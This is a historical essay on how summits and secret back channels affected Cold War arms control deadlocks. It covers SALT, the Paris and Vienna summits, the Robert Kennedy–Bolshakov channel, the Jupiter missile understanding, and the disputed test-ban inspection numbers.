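# Leader-level summits and secret channels in arms control deadlocks

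## How arms talks stall, and what leaders and private channels can change

In arms control, rival governments agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Officials do nearly all of the negotiating, but when they get stuck, heads of government sometimes take over. They may do so at a summit, where leaders negotiate or approve agreements in person, or through a back channel, a private line between two leaders' trusted envoys that most officials on both sides know nothing about. American and Soviet leaders used both during the Cold War, later presidents tried them with Iran and North Korea, and since 2023 American and Chinese leaders have discussed artificial intelligence at their own meetings. Judging whether such interventions achieve anything that officials would not have achieved is harder than the participants' memoirs suggest, and requires some knowledge of how ordinary talks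 work.

### The weapons and the agreements

The Cold War cases mostly concern strategic nuclear weapons, which have the range to reach the other superpower's territory. These are carried by land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969, at first limited missiles by counting launchers. That count lost much of its meaning once one missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). Miller (1984) records in *Politics over Promise* that the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980 and the Soviet number tripled, although SALT had put a ceiling on delivery systems in 1972. The talks also covered anti-ballistic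 missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming missiles or warheads, because a government that sees its rival building a defence has a reason to build more missiles to get through it.

Each side needs a way to verify that the other is keeping to such limits. Theorists around 1960 expected this to require inspectors in factories and military bases, and Miller credits satellites with removing most of that need. The United States also needed the CIA to agree to monitor compliance. *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) records a roundtable of former officials at which Morton Halperin, who worked at the Pentagon under President Johnson, described how the first SALT proposal was prepared. The CIA had long refused to monitor arms agreements, since accusing Moscow of a violation would have exposed the agency's sources. The proposal relied on American intelligence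 alone for verification, so it needed a promise from the CIA's director that the agency would take part.

A treaty is legally binding, and the United States can ratify one only if two thirds of the senators voting consent. A political commitment is a statement or understanding between governments that has no legal force and needs no vote. The distinction is less sharp in practice. The Senate never approved SALT II, the 1979 treaty, but both governments agreed to keep to its limits, so for some years it worked much like a political commitment. Of the first SALT agreements, the ABM Treaty went through ratification, while Congress approved the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

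### Delegations and their instructions

Diplomats usually lead the formal delegation, which includes officials from other departments, while a second interagency team stays in the capital, according to a study from Air University, the US Air Force's college. All of them work under written instructions. One full set, the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 213*, covers the round that opened in Geneva on 4 May 1973. The American delegation was to propose an equal ceiling of 2,350 ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers for each side. Only at a later meeting was it to offer a freeze on MIRVs for ICBMs. The memorandum also gives the date (1 January 1973) by which a system must have been flight-tested to escape the ban on new ones. A negotiator who thought a slightly higher ceiling would settle the matter had to ask Washington.

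In Washington the question went to the Verification Panel, a committee that the Nixon administration created in July 1969 to judge whether the United States could monitor an agreement. It became the main forum for the technical side of SALT. According to the Office of the Historian, the panel met nearly fifty times during the first SALT period, which produced seventeen sets of instructions. The National Security Council's summary of one session, *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), lists the attorney general and officials from the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the White House staff. In an hour they dealt with several items and rejected a position that the delegation had recommended. Every department with a stake in SALT also had its own committees, according to historians at the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Miller reports that President Carter later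 said SALT II had taken as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union.

Outsiders know less about the Soviet side. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) is a participants' account of the Politburo commission of that name, which supervised the negotiations from 1969. A working group, the Little Five, coordinated the departments beneath it. The American research organisation CNA (2024) found no comparable process in Russia today. It also warned that, with no agreements in force, a generation of Russian officers may never learn how to negotiate one.

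### How a deadlock arises

According to Miller, the committees aim for a position that everyone involved can accept, and each department uses whatever influence it has to protect its own interests. Halperin gave the roundtable a nontechnical example.

Early in 1968 the State Department asked the Pentagon for its view of a ban on biological weapons. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent the question to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They sent it to the Army, which passed it to the people who ran its biological weapons programme. They replied that they could accept no limits at all, and no one challenged that answer as it went back up. The Army's chief of staff saw no reason to fight his own staff, and the other chiefs did not attack one another's programmes. McNamara had a war to run and was limiting his disputes with the chiefs. He said this one belonged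 to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Rusk would not ask the president to overrule the Pentagon, so the proposal was shelved.

By Halperin's account, nobody above the programme's own staff argued that the United States needed the weapons. But each man had a reason not to overrule the level below, which gave the smallest interested office a veto. Talks had not yet begun, so this was a failure to start rather than a deadlock. In a deadlock, neither delegation can move within its instructions and neither government changes them. A request for new instructions, however, has to pass through the same levels of government. Both governments might prefer, on balance, a trade in which Moscow gives up one weapon and Washington another. If the office responsible for each weapon refuses and nobody overrules it, neither delegation can offer the trade, and the deadlock may last for years.

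By Halperin's own account, given three decades later, the new Nixon White House changed the process in 1969 by asking for a paper with several options and the arguments for and against each, rather than a recommendation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs now had to answer the president face to face. They met almost weekly, and he could not claim every week that civilisation depended on his programmes. He conceded that there would be some loss but said the services could live with it, and the president decided to eliminate the weapons. Halperin concluded that on the very biggest issues the principals will find a way to do what the president wants whatever the procedure, and that procedure matters more for issues one level down.

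### What a leader can do that a delegation cannot

The Army need not have changed its opinion between 1968 and 1969. The question had come from a leader with authority over every department, who could also overrule the answer. This power has limits. In March 1970 Nixon ordered four SALT options for his own decision, set out in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. One would have banned MIRVs, but no ban followed. Miller attributes this at least partly to domestic politics, because the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a ban, and Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought winning them over was not worth what it would take. Kissinger blamed the Soviets. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, concluded with regret that Washington had never been willing to negotiate seriously for a ban. Whoever is right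 about MIRVs, the chiefs have leverage over presidents, because a president who overrules them during the talks may need their support when the treaty reaches the Senate. Leaders as well as delegations must stay within what political scientists call a win-set, the set of deals that those with a vote at home would accept.

A leader can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Smith's team could bargain over submarines and silos, but it had no say over Berlin. In January 1971 Kissinger proposed that progress on Western access to Berlin depend on progress in SALT, according to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history by the department's historians.

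Leaders can also accept a principle and leave the details for later, which a team drafting treaty text can rarely do. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev grew tired of slow talks in Geneva in 1986, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev asked the Foreign Ministry to prepare a meeting with President Reagan. The result disappointed Chernyaev, who told a deputy minister that "big politics" mattered, not the details of negotiation, as the Hoover Institution's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* recounts. But the disagreement may be about the details. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in principle on equal totals of strategic weapons. Their governments then could not agree whether a certain Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles counted towards those totals.

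### What a private channel adds and removes

Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, defines back channels as official negotiations conducted in secret, alongside the acknowledged talks or in place of them. Back channels differ from Track 2 talks, which are held between scholars or retired officials who cannot make commitments for a government.

Part of the appeal of back channels is deniability. *Back Channel Negotiations* compares them to a student having a friend find out whether a classmate would come to the school prom. A refusal does little harm because officially nobody has asked. Back channels also allow more candour. Wanis-St. John argues that their negotiators tend to be closer to the leader than diplomats are, so their instructions bind them less and they can say what their side really wants. His example of their speed is the secret channel near Oslo, which opened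 early in 1993 and had a declaration ready by August. Formal talks between Israel and a Palestinian delegation had begun in 1991 and produced nothing in two years. Secrecy was not the only difference, however, because Israel dealt directly at Oslo with the Palestine Liberation Organization, which it had kept out of the formal talks.

When leaders negotiate without their delegations, they first lose expert checking. At the Moscow summit of 1972, Brezhnev accepted an American proposal that each side's two ABM sites be at least 1,500 kilometres apart, not knowing that the delegations in Helsinki had already compromised on 1,300. The lower figure stood and no harm resulted, but Nixon had kept Smith's experts away from Moscow, and every decision made there had to go to Helsinki to be put into treaty language. Secrecy also weakened the shared record. Nixon refused to use a State Department interpreter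 because the department would then have received copies of the record. At his first meeting with Brezhnev, the only other person present was a Soviet interpreter, who wrote the record.

The main drawback of secret channels is that they can weaken support at home. The Israeli army had no part in the Oslo talks, and according to a Palestinian negotiator it took a harder line in the next round for that reason. Wanis-St. John argues more generally that secrecy brings early breakthroughs, but constant reliance on it leads to agreements that are harder to carry out, because leaders have not prepared their publics and the people they left out organise against the result. Pruitt (2008) likewise thinks that heavy use of back channels can produce flimsy agreements with too narrow a base of support, and recommends spending time on building a broad central coalition. It is uncertain how far this applies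 to arms control. The Israeli–Palestinian agreements came in stages over years, which gave opponents time to act against them, including through bombings. Opponents of a missile treaty are in ministries and parliaments, but they too can use the time between signature and ratification to work against it.

### Summits that negotiate and summits that sign

Leaders at a public summit may negotiate or simply sign what others have already agreed. State Department historians concluded that the six American–Soviet summits from 1972 to 1979 supplemented rather than replaced the continuing negotiations, and that the leaders resolved only a limited number of arms control deadlocks. They listed some subsidiary SALT issues in 1972, a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests in June 1974, and the Soviet concessions at Vladivostok that November.

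Leaders can use the same summit to sign finished agreements and negotiate unfinished ones. Naval officers had worked out the agreement on preventing incidents at sea before Nixon left for Moscow in 1972, but the agreement on offensive missiles still needed major negotiation when he arrived. Even a summit planned only for signing can help, because a fixed date puts pressure on officials to have something ready. The historians counted few broken deadlocks, but they may have missed some because they worked without the presidential papers, where records of the most private exchanges were most likely to be.

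### Four tests and a missing sample

A claim that a leader or an envoy rescued an arms negotiation has to pass four tests.

1. Was there a real deadlock? Talks can be slow, or stop, without one. In August 1968 Washington was days from announcing the first strategic arms talks when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The long delay that followed did not come from a department's veto.
2. Did the decisive concession pass through the leaders or the channel? The compromise on 1,300 kilometres did not, although Brezhnev and Nixon discussed the same point.
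3. Would it probably have come anyway? When Kissinger visited Moscow secretly in April 1972, Brezhnev offered him a formula for ABM sites that the delegations were already discussing in Helsinki. In such a case the channel may have saved time and little else. Nobody can rerun the talks without the leaders, so the answer is always a judgement, and it is safest where papers show what each government was ready to concede beforehand.
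4. Did the deal survive? Signature, ratification and observance are separate achievements. SALT II had the first and, for some years, the third.

Even careful research on secret channels has a selection problem. Researchers can study a channel only after learning that it existed, as Wanis-St. John points out, and those who ran a successful one have good reason to write about it. Between September 1994 and October 1995, a group in Stockholm under Mahmoud Abbas and Yossi Beilin secretly drafted a framework for the hardest Israeli–Palestinian questions. After an assassin killed the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, neither side thought it feasible to reveal the draft. It became known because the negotiators eventually talked about it, and presumably those in some other channels never have.

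Hidden failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate of secret channels. If five of twenty channels succeed and become famous, but only three of the fifteen failures ever come to light, the known record shows five successes in eight, when the true rate is one in four. Formal delegations mostly fail in public, so comparing the two methods makes secret channels look better than they are. This bias affects summits less because leaders can seldom hide a meeting, though they can hide what they said there. More of the SALT record became public in 2010, thirty-eight years after the talks ended, when the Office of the Historian published extracts from Kissinger's conversations with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and transcripts of Nixon's White House tapes.

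## The failed summits at Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1961

On 31 October 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. All three stopped testing within days, without a treaty. American presidents met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, three times in the next three years. The first meeting, at Camp David in September 1959, dealt mainly with Berlin. The Paris summit of May 1960 collapsed before the leaders discussed a test ban. Khrushchev and President Kennedy discussed it at Vienna in June 1961, but neither changed his position.

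### How close a test ban was in spring 1960

Small underground explosions made a test ban hard to verify. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris, but the only distant trace of a deep underground test is a tremor, which could also come from an earthquake. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed on a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966). Even with that network, they expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from an explosion of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites, but the scientists' report contained little on how such visits would work.

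The scientists had based their estimates for underground tests on one American explosion, Rainier. Later American tests suggested that the network would perform worse than they had thought, and American theorists argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Washington wanted the estimates revised. When the scientists met again in late 1959, the Soviet team refused to reassess the network. Jacobson and Stein infer that its instructions ruled out anything implying more control posts or inspections on Soviet territory.

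One way around the problem was to leave the smallest underground tests out of the treaty. In October 1959 Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed a ban on all tests except underground ones below five kilotons, which would be subject to a two-year moratorium. In February 1960 President Eisenhower's administration offered a similar treaty without the moratorium, with the threshold set at an earthquake magnitude of 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, provided that all three governments also stopped smaller tests. Ten days later Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to a temporary moratorium on those tests, to begin once the treaty was signed and joint research on detection was arranged.

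The length of the moratorium and the number of inspections a year were still unresolved. Seismology alone could not settle the number of inspections, which also depended on how much risk of cheating Washington would accept and how many foreigners Moscow would admit. Heads of government could plausibly have bargained over both the moratorium and the inspections.

Eisenhower had limited room to negotiate. When the talks were first proposed in 1958, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a test ban separate from wider disarmament. According to Jacobson and Stein, officials seldom took such disputes to the president because they needed one another's help on other matters and because Eisenhower strongly preferred an agreed recommendation. France was another obstacle. It tested its first bomb in February 1960, and its UN delegate had said it would give up testing only if the existing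 nuclear powers in effect gave up their monopoly.

### The U-2 and the collapse in Paris

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, deep inside the Soviet Union. American officials assumed the pilot was dead and claimed that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Eisenhower then took responsibility for the flights, which made it harder for Khrushchev to blame Eisenhower's subordinates.

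Flights over Soviet territory had already caused trouble in the test-ban talks. In 1958 Western scientists wanted aircraft to collect debris from suspected explosions. Under the compromise, the country concerned would use its own aircraft on routes set in advance, perhaps with foreign observers aboard, whereas the U-2 had flown without Soviet consent.

The leaders of the four powers met in Paris on 16 May. Khrushchev dismissed Eisenhower's request to speak first. He threatened countries that lent bases for spy flights and demanded that the United States apologise, promise not to repeat the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused the other demands. After a day's recess, the leaders met again without Khrushchev, and the summit ended. Moscow also withdrew its invitation for Eisenhower to visit in June.

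A deal on Berlin was probably not within reach at Paris. The city lay inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French troops held its western half. In November 1958 Khrushchev had given the Western powers six months to accept a new arrangement there, a deadline he lifted after visiting Eisenhower in 1959. Britain and France were inclined to negotiate, but the United States and West Germany were not. On disarmament, the West had a limited plan in stages, while Khrushchev wanted general and complete disarmament. American participants later guessed that he had decided beforehand that Paris offered him nothing and had used the U-2 as a pretext. The State Department's *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective, 1955-1967*, a secret 1983 history written only from the American side, reports this guess.

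The test ban is the better candidate. But the Western governments had planned to raise it late in the conference and without the French, who wanted no part in it. Later events are also hard to interpret. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that in June Christian Herter, the secretary of state, regretted that Moscow had disowned what its own scientists had said about joint seismic research. Soviet interest may always have been weak, or the quarrel in Paris may have reduced it. In July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, when the Americans wanted about twenty. If Khrushchev had a similar figure in mind in May, the two sides would have been far apart at the summit. So they lost a chance to bargain in Paris, but probably not a finished agreement.

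### What the leaders said at Vienna

The failure at Paris led the State Department's planning staff to advise against another formal summit unless the matter was urgent or agreement very likely. The staff preferred informal exchanges, and in February 1961 three former ambassadors to Moscow gave Kennedy much the same advice. Kennedy proposed an informal meeting with Khrushchev, but the idea seemed dead after the failed US-sponsored invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April, until Moscow revived it in May. Kennedy did not want to promise agreement on a test ban in public, because failure would then be obvious. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from before the meeting shows that he preferred the phrase "a general exchange of views". Privately, he had some hope of progress because of messages passed through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington.

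When the Geneva talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet delegation asked for three administrators to run the inspection system, one Western, one communist and one neutral. All three would have to agree, so any one of them could veto an inspection. In April the American delegation reported that the Soviet negotiators would not budge "in even the most minute particular", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that the Soviets meant to avoid an early agreement.

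Kennedy spent much of the first day at Vienna, 3 June, on the danger of miscalculation. Khrushchev disliked the word and complained that the Americans wanted his country to sit like a schoolboy with its hands on the desk. They took up the test ban the next morning. According to State Department historians' summary of the American records, Khrushchev insisted on the three administrators, and Kennedy answered that the Senate would never ratify a treaty without nearly foolproof controls, because American society was so much more open than Soviet society. Khrushchev asked whether Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, wasn't secret, and Kennedy replied that he wished it were so.

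Khrushchev then offered to drop the three administrators if the United States would tie the test ban to complete disarmament. He argued that inspectors could do no harm under complete disarmament, but that without it Western controls would amount to espionage. He also pointed out that France was still testing. Kennedy replied that a test ban would at least slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that he would not wait for general disarmament unless it could come quickly. Khrushchev granted that there was some logic in this but did not change his position.

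The Soviets made the same case in a memorandum. *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, a 12 June press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, quotes its claim that three inspections a year in each country gave "completely sufficient guarantees". The memorandum also treated the Western demand for more inspections as grounds for suspicion.

The exchange on Berlin was more dangerous. Khrushchev wanted a German peace treaty. He said that if Kennedy refused, the Soviet Union would sign one with East Germany alone, and Western rights of access to Berlin would lapse. Kennedy conceded that conditions in Berlin were unsatisfactory, but said that if the Americans let themselves be driven out, nobody would trust their commitments again. Before lunch Khrushchev handed him an aide-mémoire. The published text, *Aide-mémoire from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy* (1961), repeats his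 proposals for a peace treaty and for making West Berlin a free city.

After lunch Kennedy asked for a last private talk. Khrushchev offered a six-month interim arrangement, then said that some Western troops might stay in West Berlin under an agreement registered with the United Nations. Otherwise, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany in December. He said there would be war if the West resisted, and Kennedy replied that it would be a cold winter.

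### Did Kennedy embolden Khrushchev?

On the night of 12 August, East German forces began closing the border around West Berlin, and the barrier became the Berlin Wall. At the end of August, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it carried out the first on 1 September. Many people have blamed Kennedy's performance at Vienna for the wall, the tests, or both.

Kennedy himself was the first source for this view. He told James Reston of the *New York Times* that Khrushchev "just beat hell out of me". He thought Khrushchev had judged him inexperienced and lacking in nerve. During their talks, Kennedy had repeatedly admitted American mistakes, but Khrushchev had admitted no Soviet ones in return. The belief lasted in Washington. Six years later Zbigniew Brzezinski, then on the State Department's planning staff, wrote that Khrushchev had apparently left Vienna thinking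 that bluff and bluster would work.

But Kennedy may have been exaggerating to Reston. An aide recalled that Kennedy had planned to give the journalist "a grim picture" so that Americans would take the situation seriously, though he privately believed that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even if Kennedy meant what he told Reston, he traced the damage to before the summit, saying that Khrushchev had judged him by the Bay of Pigs, seven weeks before they met.

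The chronology also suggests that Khrushchev formed his policy before Vienna. He had first threatened a separate treaty in November 1958, and soon after Paris he called for another summit within six to eight months to discuss Berlin. The plan for three administrators had already been proposed by March 1961. He brought the aide-mémoire with him to Vienna, so nothing Kennedy said there can have prompted it. Historians who think Soviet policy was set beforehand can also cite the minutes of a meeting on 26 May, at which Khrushchev told his colleagues that he would press the German question and thought war unlikely.

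This evidence is weaker for what came later. A leader may arrive with fixed demands and still learn how far he can push them. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that on 10 July, five weeks after Vienna, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision to resume testing. The interval was long enough for Kennedy's conduct to have influenced the decision, but it does not prove that it did. Washington was losing faith in the moratorium as well. In a 1961 paper, since published by the Office of the Historian, officials weighed resuming American tests because further talks would prolong a moratorium with no inspection of Soviet sites. Two days after Vienna, Kennedy discussed the Geneva talks with congressional leaders. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the question as "how to break it off so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

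The Berlin Wall does not fit well with the theory that Kennedy's performance at Vienna emboldened Khrushchev. Khrushchev had threatened to end Western access to Berlin, but the East Germans closed the border on their own side, chiefly to stop their citizens from leaving, and Western troops stayed. In October he dropped his December deadline, and he never signed the separate treaty in the form he had threatened. Some scholars argue instead that Vienna frightened Kennedy into a military build-up that helped bring about the Wall. Evidence from before the meeting suggests that Khrushchev's demands did not depend on Kennedy's performance. It is unknown whether he would have pursued them more cautiously against a tougher president.

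### Rusk's case against summits

Shortly before the Paris summit, Dean Rusk made the case against such meetings in *The President*, an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs* (Rusk, 1960). He compared summit diplomacy to a habit-forming drug, which a prudent doctor prescribes rarely and with safeguards. Rusk was then running the Rockefeller Foundation, and a year later he attended the Vienna summit with Kennedy as his secretary of state.

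Rusk's first objection was that negotiating takes too much of a president's time. A principal negotiator has to know the issues in detail, and a president can learn them only by neglecting the rest of his job. If he does not learn them, he is just reading out his staff's papers. Rusk also thought that envoys negotiate better because they must refer back to their governments. They can try out an idea without committing anyone, whereas between two heads of government "the court of last resort is in session". An American president also has less freedom at the table than he appears to have. Rusk called this the Woodrow Wilson Effect, after the president who negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in person and could not get it through the Senate.

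He also worried that public hopes put pressure on leaders to claim a victory or invent an achievement. He was skeptical of agreement in principle, often cited as a benefit of summits, and quoted George Marshall, a former secretary of state, to the effect that it means the parties have not agreed yet. He asked readers to picture two men with the power to destroy each other's countries, one impulsive and perhaps with high blood pressure, the other with a quick temper and a weak heart. He then asked whether it was wise to bring them together before others had found common ground.

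Rusk made an exception for the upcoming Paris meeting. He wrote that Soviet policy might be changing, and that Khrushchev might even need summits to make changes at home, so Eisenhower was entitled to find out. The events in Paris then supported much of Rusk's general argument against summits. A quarrel that a foreign ministry could have carried on by letter became a public test of two leaders' dignity, in which neither could easily give way. The Geneva delegations, who had no such prestige at stake, went on negotiating.

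Both presidents prepared extensively, although the meetings' failure is usually blamed on poor preparation. State Department historians lend that explanation some support, describing the summits from 1955 to 1967 as ad hoc, unlike those of the 1970s. But before Paris, Western working groups spent months on common positions, which the foreign ministers reviewed. Kennedy read the records of every earlier official conversation with Khrushchev and was still studying on the plane to Vienna.

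Nearly all of this work took place on the Western side. The Western governments had agreed with one another on Berlin but had not found terms that Khrushchev might accept. Kennedy had studied Khrushchev but had no draft to discuss with him. The informality that officials recommended after Paris made this worse because it removed the pressure to narrow differences in advance.

The test ban is hard to square with the reply. The two sides had prepared it together more thoroughly than any other subject, through two and a half years of diplomacy and several rounds of talks among scientists. By spring 1960 that work had reduced the dispute to a few questions that leaders might have settled. By June 1961 the American delegation had told Kennedy that Moscow was not ready to settle them. Better preparation might have spared him the meeting, but it could not have produced a Soviet concession. Britain,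 the United States and the Soviet Union did sign a test ban in 1963, but it did not cover underground tests.

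## Private messengers and the test ban, 1961 to 1963

While the Geneva delegations argued over inspections, President Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged messages through people who had no part in the talks, including the president's brother, a Soviet intelligence officer and an American magazine editor. Private messages helped end the Cuban missile crisis and restart the test-ban talks in 1963, but imprecise private remarks had done much to stall those talks a few months earlier.

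### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet press attaché in Washington, reported to military intelligence. According to TIME, the American reporter Frank Holeman introduced him to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, in May 1961. The two met at least 35 times over the next nineteen months, the historian Timothy Naftali writes in *JFK’s Russian Conspiracy* (Slate, 2017). They often met in Kennedy's office at the Justice Department, without the CIA's knowledge. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, learned the extent of the contact only three decades later.

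The president used these meetings to try out positions that he expected officials in Washington to block if they heard of them too early. His government publicly asked for twenty on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Robert Kennedy told Bolshakov that ten would be enough, and that the United States could compromise if Moscow made a proposal first. Khrushchev therefore had reason to think that the United States would accept fewer inspections than it asked for in public.

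Bolshakov had no such freedom. Moscow decided what he could discuss and how he should raise it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global*. At their first meeting, Robert Kennedy let him know that the president was ready for a summit, wanted a test ban above all, did not want to negotiate over Berlin and feared that Khrushchev thought him weak. Kennedy learned little about Khrushchev in return and came away with the mistaken impression that Khrushchev would accept the president's conditions for the Vienna summit. As a result, the president went to Vienna more hopeful than the reports from Geneva justified.

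Wanis-St. John observes that secret envoys tend to be close to their leaders, but only one of these two men was. Naftali still credits the channel with preparing the agreement at Vienna on a neutral Laos, and thinks it may explain why Soviet tanks later withdrew from a standoff in Berlin. But Bolshakov worked from a script, and could be no more truthful than the people who wrote it. In 1962, while Soviet ships were carrying nuclear missiles to Cuba, he passed on assurances that the weapons going there were purely defensive, which he may well have believed. Kennedy complained in his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962* that Soviet representatives had given such assurances both publicly and privately. The brothers came to suspect Bolshakov of spreading disinformation, and turned to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

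### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey

Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. The next day Bolshakov reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy "and his circle" would consider trading the American missiles in Turkey and Italy for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Bolshakov had heard this from two journalists, Holeman and Charles Bartlett, according to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017). The article argues that the president had not authorised the offer. A day earlier he had said he would negotiate over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey only after Moscow had agreed to withdraw from Cuba. The journalists may have garbled this two-stage idea, or Bolshakov may have misunderstood them.

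By 26 October Khrushchev seemed ready to withdraw his missiles in return for an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. On the morning of 27 October he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to The American Interest, Bolshakov's report probably helped prompt the new demand, along with a newspaper column that suggested the same trade. If so, an unauthorised hint made the most dangerous day of the crisis worse. Turkey was certain to denounce a public bargain over its bases, and a long dispute would have given Soviet crews time to finish the missile sites in Cuba.

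That evening Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to come to the Justice Department. Kennedy wrote in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he first raised the continuing work on the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, then told Dobrynin that a U-2 and its pilot had been lost over the island. Dobrynin reported in his *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that they talked alone, and that Kennedy said the military wanted to arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba in exchange for the verified removal of the Soviet missiles. Kennedy also privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months. The National Security Archive explains that this assurance had to stay secret because the public and the NATO allies would have seen it as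 a concession to blackmail.

Two days later Dobrynin brought an unsigned letter from Khrushchev about the arrangement. Robert Kennedy recorded in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he thought it misdescribed their conversation. They met again on 30 October. According to the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on the Turkish bases, but said Washington would carry it out without mentioning Cuba and that he would not put it in a letter.

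Whether this was a trade depends partly on the definition. The American Interest says it was not quite one, because Washington presented the withdrawal as something it would do anyway and left nothing to bargain over. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein calls it a hedged promise. However, Khrushchev had asked for the Jupiter missiles to be removed, and he now had an assurance that they would be.

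American officials kept the secret by denying that there had been a deal. When Washington confirmed early in 1963 that it was preparing to dismantle the Jupiters, TIME acknowledged that this looked like a bargain, possibly connected with the test ban, but said it was not one. It also wrote that the United States had "forced" Khrushchev to remove his missiles. Lyndon Johnson, who became president that November, was not in the small group that approved the assurance. A White House memorandum from Nixon's presidency, available from the Office of the Historian, summarizes the 1962 understanding without mentioning Turkey. It describes an implicit understanding in which the Soviets had removed their missiles and the United States had not invaded Cuba.

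An official who knew only this version would conclude that Kennedy had won by standing firm, which is partly right. The American Interest argues that Robert Kennedy's main message was a warning of imminent attack, and that Khrushchev had decided to give in before Dobrynin's cable reached him. But that argument concerns Khrushchev's reasons and does not change what Kennedy was willing to give up. Bernstein finds that Kennedy and some of his advisers were more flexible in private than the memoirists admitted. By hiding the concession, they made it harder for a later president to offer a similar one without looking weaker than Kennedy.

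### How a private number became a deadlock

In the letters that ended the crisis on 28 October, quoted in a State Department note, Khrushchev asked to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day and named a test ban among his priorities. The main obstacle to a test ban was still the number of inspections. Washington had asked for between 12 and 20 a year. The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that this range allowed one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists put these tremors at no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. An American research programme called Vela then found fewer of these tremors than expected, so Washington could ask for fewer inspections.

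The Americans did not say how much less. Moscow had offered three inspections in 1960 but had rejected any since November 1961, and Dean saw no point in discussing numbers until it again accepted inspections in principle. The draft treaty that Washington and London presented in August 1962 left the number open.

On 30 October Dean talked with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York. Soviet officials later claimed that Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean denied this. He wrote that when Kuznetsov asked whether two or three would do, he replied "emphatically no" but promised that the United States would be reasonable. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave a slightly different account in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, saying that Dean had spoken of "a small number" without naming a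 figure. The Soviet government had once offered three inspections, so it could easily have taken this to mean three.

Dean and Kuznetsov met again on 7 November, and this time Dean proposed a range of eight to ten inspections. A member of the Soviet mission later checked the figure with Dean's interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, and repeated it correctly. So Soviet diplomats had the right figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. They may not have passed it on, or Khrushchev may have taken it for an opening bid. The American accounts also disagree about what Kuznetsov said that day. Dean remembered him reading out a demand for no more than two or three inspections, but Foster said Kuznetsov had still ruled out any. Such a large difference between two American accounts of the same meeting makes an honest Soviet mistake easier to believe.

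Khrushchev had apparently heard a low figure from another source. A Soviet official named Zhukov claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him that two or three inspections would be enough. The claim is third-hand. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, passed it on to Rusk after a trip to Moscow, and Rusk recorded it in a *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*.

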